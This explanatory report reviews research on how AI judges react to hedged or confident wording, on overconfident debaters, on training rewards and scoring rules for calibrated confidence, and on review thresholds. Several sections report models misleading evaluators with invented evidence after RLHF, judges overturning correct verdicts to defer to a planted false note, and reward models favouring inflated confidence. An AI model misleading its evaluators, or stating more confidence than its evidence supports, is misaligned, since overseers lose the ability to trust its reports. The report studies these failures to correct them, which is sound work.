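These judges penalised hedged answers most, but they also preferred flat assertions to emphatic ones. A hedged right answer did better against an emphatic wrong answer than against a plain wrong one. Since readers take flat assertions as confident, the judges did favour answers that sounded sure, as people often say AI judges do, but they favoured them less when the wording was emphatic.

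Some of the penalty for strengtheners may be for clumsy writing, as in the test answer "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". Some of the hedges are also questionable, since about a fifth of them were "seems unlikely", "I don't know" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which arguably change what an answer claims.

When the judges graded GPT-4's right answers one at a time, hedges lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B more than in the pairs, even though the judges could see the reference answer. Hedges lowered the other three judges' accuracy less. GPT-4o accepted 93% of these answers when they were plain, 91% with a strengthener and 74% with a hedge. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate dropped from 95% to 48% with a hedge. It also rejected more wrong answers when they were hedged (87%, up from 47%), but that was because it rejected hedged answers whether they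 were right or wrong.

Stronger judges were more robust in the paired test. The trend was less regular with single answers, because Llama 3 70B dropped only from 95% to 92%, much less than GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that slightly favoured hedged answers, but this is doubtful because their figures conflict. The percentages for one of the two question sets imply that hedges turned about 17 of GPT-4 Turbo's correct verdicts into incorrect ones, while the combined figures imply only about five across both sets.

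The bias was large enough to reverse a comparison between models. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 59% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, it preferred them only 23% of the time.

Human graders hardly reacted to the markers. Nine people, three for each type of wording, graded 100 answers and were right 87% of the time for each type. They also had the reference answers, so they only had to compare two texts. The result is therefore compatible with the evidence that hedges affect people who have to decide for themselves whether an answer is true.

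Whether a judge is wrong to penalize hedging also depends on whether it has the reference answer. A hedge is irrelevant to whether an answer is right when the judge can see the correct total, but it can be useful evidence when the judge can't. If a judge can't read the scan, and the model's hedged totals are right only 33% of the time, like Model B's, the judge should doubt them. In the experiment, the hedges had no connection to errors, so penalizing them could only be a mistake. Penalizing them may be a reasonable inference when a model's hedges are informative.

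### Newer judges and factual errors

Judges from 2025 are good at penalizing plain factual errors. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, gave six judges 50 questions, each with a clean answer and 11 altered versions. A factual error cut the average score from 9.20 to 3.38 out of 10 with GPT-5.1, and from 8.96 to 3.22 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Padding an answer with extra words barely changed the score (from 9.12 to 8.78 with GPT-4o).

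This result is encouraging, but the study did not test confident wording. One of the 11 alterations concerned tone, but it covered politeness and emotion, and no version stated the same error in hedged wording. The scores are also hard to reconcile with how the researchers chose the answers. They kept an altered version only if a GPT-4o judge gave it at least 9, yet GPT-4o later gave the versions with factual errors an average of 4.00.

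*Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence on whether plausible prose can fool a judge. In the study, 27 models watched short videos of people talking, rated each speaker's personality and explained their ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the explanations from 1 to 10. For every model, explanations of wrong ratings scored 2.1 to 3.4 points lower than explanations of right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations, for instance, averaged 7.99 when its ratings were right and 5.00 when they were wrong.

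Kang and colleagues conclude that the judge tracks correctness and not style. However, the judge had the true ratings and a list of human-verified observations, so it could spot when an explanation supported the wrong rating. The result shows that a fairly weak judge can use a reference, but not that it would resist a confident explanation without one. The researchers also did not vary the tone of the explanations.

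### How a rubric can make tone matter more

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, acting as judges, resisted tone less well when they had to reason through explicit criteria. The judges compared two summaries of the same document. One model had written the summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the right verdict was a tie. The researchers then rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without changing its facts.

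They measured what share of the resulting movement in verdicts went towards the assertive summary:

$$\text{anchoring} = \frac{F}{F + O + T}$$

*F*, *O* and *T* are the increases in the shares of verdicts for the assertive summary, for the other summary and for a tie. A decrease counts as zero. Suppose each summary at first wins 10% of the time and the other 80% of verdicts are ties. If the assertive summary's share then rises to 20%, while the other summary's stays at 10% and ties fall to 70%, the anchoring score is 1, even though as few as 10% of the verdicts may have changed. The size of *F* therefore matters as much as the score.

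Tapwal and colleagues compared three protocols for judging summaries. In the first, the judge gave a direct verdict and a short explanation. In the second, it followed a rubric covering accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations. It could not edit these notes afterwards, and had to score the summaries from the notes alone before ranking them.

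| Protocol | Anchoring | Rise in verdicts for the assertive summary | Explanations that matched the assertive cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.35–0.65 | 4–11 points | 48–67% |
| Rubric | 0.90–0.96 | 8–14 points | 50–70% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 0–0.15 | 0–2 points | 18–26% |

The researchers explain that an assertive tone earns extra credit on criteria such as fluency. A rubric gives the judge more chances to reward tone and a plausible way to justify each reward. For example, the judge may praise certainty as precision. But the anchoring scores overstate the rubric's harm, because the actual shifts in verdicts overlap with those of the direct judges.

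Proof-Before-Preference probably works because the judge has to find evidence before choosing a summary, rather than to justify a choice it has already made. The test also favored this method, because the summaries in each pair were equivalent and the method already produced ties on 82% to 94% of pairs with no assertive rewriting and no labels. A harder test would make the assertive summary worse and check whether the judge picks the better one. The study also reports no confidence intervals and covers only summaries, so it is better evidence that rubrics can backfire than that they usually do.

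### Judges that can check for themselves

Some judges have tools that let them check claims by running code, querying a database or inspecting files. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges still rely on other people's claims. Four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, decided whether AI agents had completed tasks such as fixing software or moving a database. The researchers recorded each judge's usual verdict, then repeated the evaluation with a note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

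When the judge's own verdict was right, the false note overturned it in up to 40% of cases, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, both with and without the note. It gave a score of 0.99 without the note, but with the note it deferred to the expert, lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the agent.

In a separate test with Sonnet 4.6 that varied only how certain the note sounded, the note's effect fell steadily as the wording weakened from "definitely" to "likely", "appears" and "might". But even a note whose writer admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

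A panel of three models reviewed the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, Sonnet and Opus. It found that in 67% of Sonnet's and 75% of Opus's, the judge had investigated as usual and reached the right conclusion, then reversed it to agree with the note. Opus was on the panel and broke ties, so it helped classify its own reversals. Both judges also deferred to the note more often in runs where they investigated longer. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that more effort doesn't help, but harder cases may take longer and leave more room for doubt.

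A reviewer's note is different from the tone of the answer itself. The study's closest test of a boastful agent was a note placed in the middle of the agent's own record, which had about half the effect of a note in the judge's instructions. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming success also overturned fewer correct verdicts than notes claiming failure. An agent that announces "All 200 rows migrated successfully" may therefore have less influence than an outside expert who condemns its work, but the study didn't test such announcements directly.

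### Debaters grow more confident

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or another model decides who is right. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors. A judge might also use the debaters' confidence as a clue, but this would work only if a debater with a weak case became less confident.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models hold 60 debates on policy questions. After each of three speeches, both sides privately stated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. The researchers also had models debate copies of themselves, with these average results:

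| Debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Copies, with each side's number visible to the other | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

In 62% of the debates between different models, both sides ended the debate putting their own chance of winning above 75%. Both could have had grounds for optimism in a particular debate, because neither had seen the other's latest speech when it stated its chances, so the paper's description of this result as "logically impossible" is a little too strong. But the debaters' estimates averaged 83%, and a calibrated group must average 50% because half of all debaters lose.

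A prompt that asked debaters to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise in their confidence to 3 points. But their confidence started at 67%, so they were still far too confident. The study can't show whether the more confident side tended to have the better case, because there was no reliable record of who had won. The AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

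Confidence also rises in debates where the models can change their answers. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) measured token probabilities as models with different personas discussed moral questions. By the end, the models assigned a higher probability to their chosen answer whether or not they had changed it. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect until they agreed, and a model that gave up its answer often became more confident in its opponent's.

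Some of that increase is reasonable, because agreement between two models is evidence for the answer if their errors are unrelated. In *CRAwDAD*, the discussion corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with over 90% confidence. But agreement adds no evidence if both models misread the smudge in the same way, and the clerk would still see higher confidence.

### A confident falsehood against a hedged truth

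The paired test by Lee and colleagues comes closest to showing whether an AI judge prefers a confident falsehood to a hedged truth. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was worded confidently, GPT-4o still chose the right answer 90% of the time, while Llama 3 8B did little better than chance. The test used short answers to fairly easy questions, with no arguments for either answer.

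In Agarwal and Khanna's *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one copy of a model gave a true answer, a second vigorously defended a false one, and a third chose between them. The judges often picked the false answer, and with high confidence. All five models tested were small. The researchers also varied the length of the arguments, not the markers of confidence. Longer arguments leave more room to support a false claim, so the judges may have been persuaded by the arguments rather than their tone.

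*CRAwDAD* leaves the same question open. Its debaters were more likely to accept arguments that came with higher confidence scores, but those arguments may also have been better. Separating the two effects would require attaching different scores to the same argument.

People don't reliably recognize a false argument either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when listeners were unsure, models were equally persuasive whether they argued for true or false answers. Arguments for the true answer were more persuasive only with listeners who were already confident in it. The experiment did not isolate the effect of wording, so it cannot show how much less persuasive people find an argument for a true answer when it is hedged.

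### Making judges less sensitive to tone

The most direct remedy is to have another model remove the markers before the judge sees an answer. As a rough estimate from the results for plain pairs, removing the hedge from the right answer would raise GPT-4o's accuracy from 88% to 93% and Llama 3 8B's from 47% to 77%. These are upper limits because they assume perfect rewriting. A careless rewrite could turn "The total is either $1,430 or $1,480" into a single total, an answer the original model never gave.

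Reference answers help an AI judge catch errors, but tone can still affect its verdict, as GPT-4o's reaction to correct but hedged answers shows. For something as simple as an invoice total, ordinary software can extract the amount and compare it with the reference, so tone has no effect. This method doesn't work for essays or summaries, which have no single amount to extract.

Tapwal and colleagues' results support blind comparison, which means hiding who wrote each answer and what earlier reviewers thought of it. When they showed judges false labels for the source of each summary and then revealed the true ones, direct and rubric judges changed at least three quarters of their verdicts, although the summaries were the same. Judges using Proof-Before-Preference changed 5% to 22%. But hiding labels doesn't remove confident wording from the answer itself.

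Instructions to ignore tone are cheap and help somewhat. Lee and colleagues warned judges that the markers might be deceptive, and separately asked them to reason step by step. Both reduced the bias without removing it. Brown and colleagues tried four defences against the expert's note, with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge:

| Defence | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
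| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist that demands evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass that audits failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The instruction prevented the most harm, but it also made the judge ignore some notes that were right. Suppose a judge would get 800 of 1,000 verdicts right on its own, and each of the 1,000 is contradicted by a note. With no defence, the judge changes 144 right verdicts to wrong ones and corrects 60 wrong ones, a net loss of 84. With the instruction, it loses 40 and corrects 24, a net loss of 16. At these rates, the instruction helps a judge that is right more than about 58% of the time on its own, and hurts a less accurate one. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note to expect, so it may work less well against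 other cues.

Removing or ignoring every marker also has a drawback when the company uses the judge's scores to rank models. If one model writes "The total is $1,480" and another writes "The total is probably $1,480, but one digit is smudged", a judge that ignores the difference gives them the same score, and the second model gets no credit for a warning the clerk could use. To reward such warnings, the company would have to score hedges separately, by checking whether they appear on the totals that turn out to be wrong.

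## How training and incentives shape expressed confidence

A judge that marks down hedged answers can affect training as well as model rankings. If a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, the model learns to stop hedging, even when the input is hard to read, such as a smudged scan. Economists analyse this kind of problem by treating a claim as a message from an informed sender to a receiver who acts on it. How much the receiver can learn depends on what the sender gains by making the claim.

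The analysis applies even if a language model doesn't want anything. Training reinforces whatever wording is rewarded, so the reward takes the place of the sender's interests.

### When a costless claim carries information

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes an employer with two jobs to fill and an applicant, Sally, who alone knows her ability. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can take her word. If one job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

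In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed cases between these extremes, where the sender's and receiver's interests partly agree. They proved that the sender then reports only a range that contains the truth, and that the receiver does better when their interests are closer.

A simple version shows why. Suppose a model's chance of having read a total correctly, *p*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The clerk wants to believe exactly *p*, but the model's reward is highest when the clerk believes *p* + *b*, and the clerk knows this. Exact numbers can't work, because the model would inflate every number and the clerk would discount it. Two messages, "doubtful" and "confident", can work if the model switches between them at some cutoff *x*. The clerk then believes *x*/2 on reading "doubtful" and (1 + *x*)/2 on reading "confident". At the cutoff,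 both messages must earn the same reward, so *x* + *b* lies halfway between those beliefs:

$$x + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1+x}{2}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

If *b* is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. "Doubtful" then means 15% on average and "confident" means 65%, and no finer distinction is possible. If *b* is 0.05, a third message is possible. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the model would use the same wording for every total.

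Another outcome is always possible, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to make them informative. Farrell and Rabin think people seldom behave that way, and instead start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Chatbot users can easily understand the words, but few know what the training rewarded, so it is harder for them to answer the second question.

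### What changes when someone checks later

Suppose a flatly stated total earns the model 1 point because the clerk approves it, and a hedged total earns 0 because the clerk opens the scan. Flat statements always pay, so they carry no information. Now suppose an auditor later checks a share *a* of the approved totals and deducts *k* points for each wrong one. A flat statement pays only if

$$1 - a\,k\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{1}{a\,k}$$

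If the auditor checks a quarter of the totals and deducts 10 points per error, a flat statement benefits the model only when it has more than a 60% chance of being right. Flat statements now give the clerk some information about whether a total is right, even though the clerk still can't verify it on the spot. In the economic model in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, senders who are penalized for misreporting still exaggerate, but their claims remain partly informative.

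People also learn from finding out whether an answer was right. Besides the test that showed people only the opening words of a reply, Zhou and colleagues ran a 50-round game with three groups of 25 people. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer about a capital city, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero if they chose to look up the answer instead. They learned the result after every round.

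In the first group, strongly worded answers were always right and hedged answers were always wrong. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of the strongly worded answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. In the second group, five of the first 20 answers were strongly worded but wrong. Players chose well in 76% of those early rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, even though the wording had become reliable. In the third group, five early answers were hedged but right. Players did worse at first, choosing well in 66% of the early rounds, but recovered to 98% in the later ones.

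A few confident errors did more lasting damage than a few needless hedges. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones.

### What raters and reward models favoured

When developers train a model on human preferences, they reward it for responses that raters approve of at the time of reading. Zhou and colleagues looked for a bias against hedging in four public datasets of such preferences. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Raters didn't favour strengtheners, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts.

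These differences are small, and raters may have rejected some hedged texts because the answers were worse. The researchers avoided that problem by giving a reward model trained on the datasets only the opening words of replies. It scored plain openings at 4.03 on average, strengthened ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86. AI judges showed the same order of preference. Models trained on human feedback also used more strengtheners than hedges, while the base models from the same families did the reverse.

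In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a random high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a random low score (0 to 3) to an identical copy. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether or not raters had originally rejected the answer. Training a model on such a reward teaches it to state high confidence regardless of the evidence.

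The researchers tried two remedies. In PPO-M, they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. In PPO-C, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r̂* is the answer's score when its stated confidence is removed, *r̄* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains a point if the model states 100% confidence and loses a point if it states 0%. Both remedies generally lowered the ECE of two small models compared with ordinary training, without reducing accuracy much.

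However, PPO-C's adjustment is linear in *s*, so it always rewards stating either 100% or 0% most, depending on whether the model's expected score is above average. A model that is 70% sure of an above-average score therefore has no incentive to state 70%. Both remedies also tie confidence to the reward model's scores, which may not reflect whether an answer is true.

These results come from reward models and chatbots from 2023 and 2024. Later work suggests that raters' preferences were only part of the cause, because models trained without raters, on automatic right-or-wrong scores, also became overconfident.

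### Did training teach models to mislead?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that training small models with RLHF barely improved their correctness but made their errors harder to catch. The models answered questions about long stories, giving an argument for each answer, and wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised the share of wrong story answers that evaluators accepted from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs, the share rose by 18 percentage points. Some of the trained model's arguments relied on invented evidence.

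In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the code. The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained, and the reward model was never given the story. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could respond only to how plausible an argument sounded.

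A rerun of one of the three setups used the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. A second rerun kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the stories short again. The model learned little, but the misleading pattern didn't return, so missing evidence alone doesn't explain the original result.

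Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they still consider the risk plausible. But the 2024 figures are poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people, and better evidence about training in which the grader lacks the source. For example, if a company asked raters to judge invoice readings without showing them the scans, the raters could judge the readings only by whether they looked right.

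### Why guessing wins on benchmarks

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also blame scoring rules. They show that a base model will make some errors even if its training data contain none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could use to infer them. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but most benchmarks discourage that answer.

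If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. In the earlier example of 100 invoices with ten smudged ones, a model that guesses the smudged totals and gets half right scores 95, while one that abstains on them scores 90.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. The expected score of an answer is then

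$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Answering therefore raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than the threshold *t*. With *t* at 0.75, the paper's formula deducts 3 points for an error, although the paper states 2. The guessing model now scores 95 − 15 = 80, while the abstaining one still scores 90.

Stating the confidence threshold *t* matters because no fixed policy for when to answer is best at every error penalty. A cautious model scores higher than a bold one only when the penalty is large. A model that answers only when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold can do well at every penalty, and graders can test for this behavior by varying *t*.

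Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric might still score "I don't know" below a reply with made-up facts. The paper shows that this kind of scoring rewards guessing, but it does not measure how strongly developers respond to that incentive. Still, when Yona and colleagues plotted results on a verified version of SimpleQA in 2026, most leading models rarely declined to answer, and those that made fewer errors did so by withholding many right answers.

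The argument applies more directly to abstaining than to hedging. A grader that only extracts the amount gives "probably $1,480" the same mark as "$1,480", so hedging doesn't affect the score. With an AI judge, hedging can lower the score, as it did with GPT-4o.

### A score that rewards the true probability

A penalty threshold teaches a model when to answer. To teach it what number to state, the reward has to be highest when the number is accurate. The Brier score has this property. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*. The expected squared error is

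$$p\,(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p\,(1-p)$$

The model's stated number doesn't affect the last term, and the first term is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. For a digit with an even chance of being an 8, the average penalty is 0.50 for stating 100% and 0.25 for stating 50%. Without the squaring, the penalty is the plain gap between confidence and outcome. Its expected value is then a straight line in *q*, and the best report is 0% or 100%, as in PPO-C.

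The Brier score alone makes a bad training reward, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fixed this by adding a point for being right:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states its true probability earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². That rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, doesn't guarantee this because its penalties are too harsh. The table compares the average reward for two responses to the smudged total:

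| Reward | Best guess, stating 50% | Deliberately wrong total, stating 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.25 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.19 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.25 | 0 |

Only the last reward favours the honest guess.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs per question and left out neither, one or both of the relevant ones, in equal shares. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other sets, including trivia, science and mathematics:

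| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness plus Brier reward | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

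With the correctness reward alone, the ECE equaled the error rate in both tests and the AUROC was 0.50, the same scores a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time. Adding the Brier term made the stated confidence useful with almost no loss of accuracy.

The difference in calibration between the correctness-trained and Brier-trained models came mostly from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the Brier-trained model to skip that reasoning raised its ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09.

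The gains were smaller on unfamiliar questions, where an ECE of 0.21 means that stated confidence was still far from actual accuracy. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers, the inconsistency that DINCO corrects after the fact. At an AUROC of 0.68 or 0.69, many wrong answers still have confidence similar to that of right ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on mathematics problems. A version first trained on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis had the best calibration on other subjects, with an expected calibration error of 0.18, compared with 0.25 without the examples. But it was less accurate on those subjects, at 44% compared with 51%.

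### Training through a reader

Scoring a percentage does nothing for the wording around it. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained a model on how a reader reacts to its whole reply. For each of 10,000 trivia questions, a speaker model wrote ten replies. A second model, the listener, decided whether to accept each one. The researchers hid the answer itself from the listener, so that it had to judge by the phrasing. They then trained the speaker to prefer some outcomes over others, from best to worst:

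1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

People who didn't know the answers judged the model's replies from before and after training. They accepted 32 of 42 incorrect replies from before training and 17 of 41 from after it. The number of correct replies they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30. Some of the improvement came from abstention, which rose from under 1% of replies to 25% in the automated tests, although the training data contained no abstentions. The human test involved only five people and one small model.

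The trained model also sounded more confident when it was right. It added more detail and was sometimes rude, as when it explained an answer about Pearl Harbor with "Duh." These cues help readers only to the extent that the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. When it is wrong without any internal sign of doubt, this training could make the error more convincing.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, reward a model for the forecasts that its text allows a reader to make. The model writes a paragraph *z*. A reader, played by another model during training, uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question *x*. The reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true answer *y*:

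$$R = \log f(x, z)_y$$

To see how this treats different kinds of doubt, suppose the reader hasn't seen the scan and, without help, considers all ten digits equally likely. The digit is in fact a 3 or an 8, with equal chances:

| Model's text | Reader's forecast | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Either $1,430 or $1,480, equally likely" | 50% on each | −0.69 |
| "$1,480, and I'm 90% sure" | 90% on the 8, the rest spread over nine digits | −2.30 |
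| "I can't read that digit" | 10% on every digit | −2.30 |

The precise hedge earns by far the highest reward, and the overconfident answer earns no more than a refusal. A deliberately wrong total doesn't help here, even though the reward is logarithmic. If the model writes that the total is certainly not $1,490, the reader still has nine possible digits to choose from, and the reward is −2.20.

Before this stage, Band and colleagues taught the model to write confidence statements. They sampled many paragraphs on each topic, had another model summarise them with confidence levels based on how often each claim appeared, and trained on the summaries. The finished version of Llama 2 7B was about as accurate as versions trained only for factual accuracy, and better calibrated. Its calibration also improved on scientific questions and biographies, which it hadn't been trained on.

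By 2026, researchers were also training models to assess the evidence itself, as NOVA does for retrieved passages and TIDE does for missing or mismatched images. Yona and colleagues, however, cite work from 2025 in which models learned to confess to deliberate rule-breaking, but the habit did not extend to factual errors. They think this is because a model can't report an error it has no internal sign of.

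### Limits of rewarding calibration

All these rewards for accurate confidence require known correct answers. A company could get these for invoices by confirming totals with suppliers, but an essay or a strategy memo has no single right answer. Band and colleagues' first stage avoids the problem by measuring how often a claim recurs across samples, which doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true. But this teaches the model to express its own confidence faithfully, which doesn't prevent it from being confident in a false claim.

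Rewards for doubt are also easy to game. If a developer rewarded every hedge, a model would score highest by hedging on all 100 totals. LACIE's ranking has a subtler gap, because a wrong answer that the listener rejects counts as much as a right answer that the listener accepts. A model could in principle score well by giving wrong answers in a hesitant tone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues didn't see this happen, and accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed about the same. Stronger optimisation might lead a model to exploit the gap, which Damani and colleagues closed by rewarding correctness separately.

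Proper scoring rules are harder to game, but they teach a model to notice bad evidence only if bad evidence is common enough in training. Suppose a share *f* of the training invoices are smudged, the model reads those correctly half the time, and it reads the rest perfectly. One version of the model states 50% on the smudged totals and 100% on the others. Another ignores the smudges and states its overall accuracy every time. The second version's average Brier score is worse by

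$$\frac{f\,(1-f)}{4}$$

If 10% of the invoices are smudged, the difference is 0.0225 per invoice. At 1% it is 0.0025. With only clean scans it is zero, so training does not reward the model for lowering its confidence on bad scans.

Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA training avoided this because two thirds of the questions lacked at least one relevant paragraph. Their tests on other datasets show that calibration carried over to new subjects, but not that it would carry over to blurred images or contradictory documents. Two other results give reason to doubt that it would. A correction fitted to clean food photos made Qwen2-VL's confidence more misleading on dark photos, and training a model only on black images barely helped it with mismatched ones. A company that wants a model to hedge on smudged invoices would have to include many of them in training and confirm their totals from a source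 other than the scan.

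## Using stated confidence to decide what to check

A company that can't check every invoice total can accept the ones with high stated confidence and have its clerk review the rest. Coverage is the share of answers the company accepts without review. It also needs to know the error rate among those accepted answers. If it accepts every answer whose confidence *c* is at least a threshold *τ*, then

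$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{error rate}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}$$

where *N* is the number of answers and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A higher threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers the error rate if right answers tend to have higher confidence. In the video study *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.92 cut the error rate from 24% to 2%, but coverage fell from 99% to 17%.

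### Setting the threshold

Suppose a review costs *r* and always catches an error, and an uncaught error costs *L*. Accepting an answer that has probability *p* of being right costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so accepting is cheaper than reviewing when

$$p > 1 - \frac{r}{L}$$

This is a version of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. The rule doesn't require exact probabilities, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, it only matters whether *p* is above 80%, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies the same reasoning to content moderation and calculates the cost of review from the reviewers' time and hourly pay.

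If a phone call to a supplier costs $5 and a wrong payment costs $50, a call is worth making when confidence in the total is below 90%. With Model A, accepting all 100 totals costs $500 in wrong payments, and checking them all costs $500 in calls. Because Model A states 90% for every total, the company can't save money by choosing which ones to check. With Model B, the company can accept the 85 totals stated at 99% and check the 15 stated at 60%, which costs $75 in calls.

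Reviewers also miss some errors. If they catch only a share *h* of all errors, the threshold becomes 1 − *r*/(*hL*). With *h* at 0.8, it falls from 90% to 87.5%, because a less effective review is worth its cost in fewer cases. But a company with a fixed reliability target needs more reviews when its reviewers are worse. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents in business, found that lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points on average.

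Often, the reviewer's time limits how many answers can be checked. A clerk with time for 15 reviews can rank the totals by stated confidence and check the 15 lowest, without setting a threshold. This finds all ten of Model B's errors but, on average, only 1.5 of Model A's, because Model A states the same confidence for every total.

Now suppose the scanner develops a fault and 60 of B's totals are wrong, but B still flags only 15 with a confidence of 60%. The clerk can catch at most 15 errors, so at least 45 of the 85 accepted totals are wrong (53%), compared with none before. Coverage is 85% in both batches, so the clerk can't tell from the workload that anything has changed.

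### Review queues on real data

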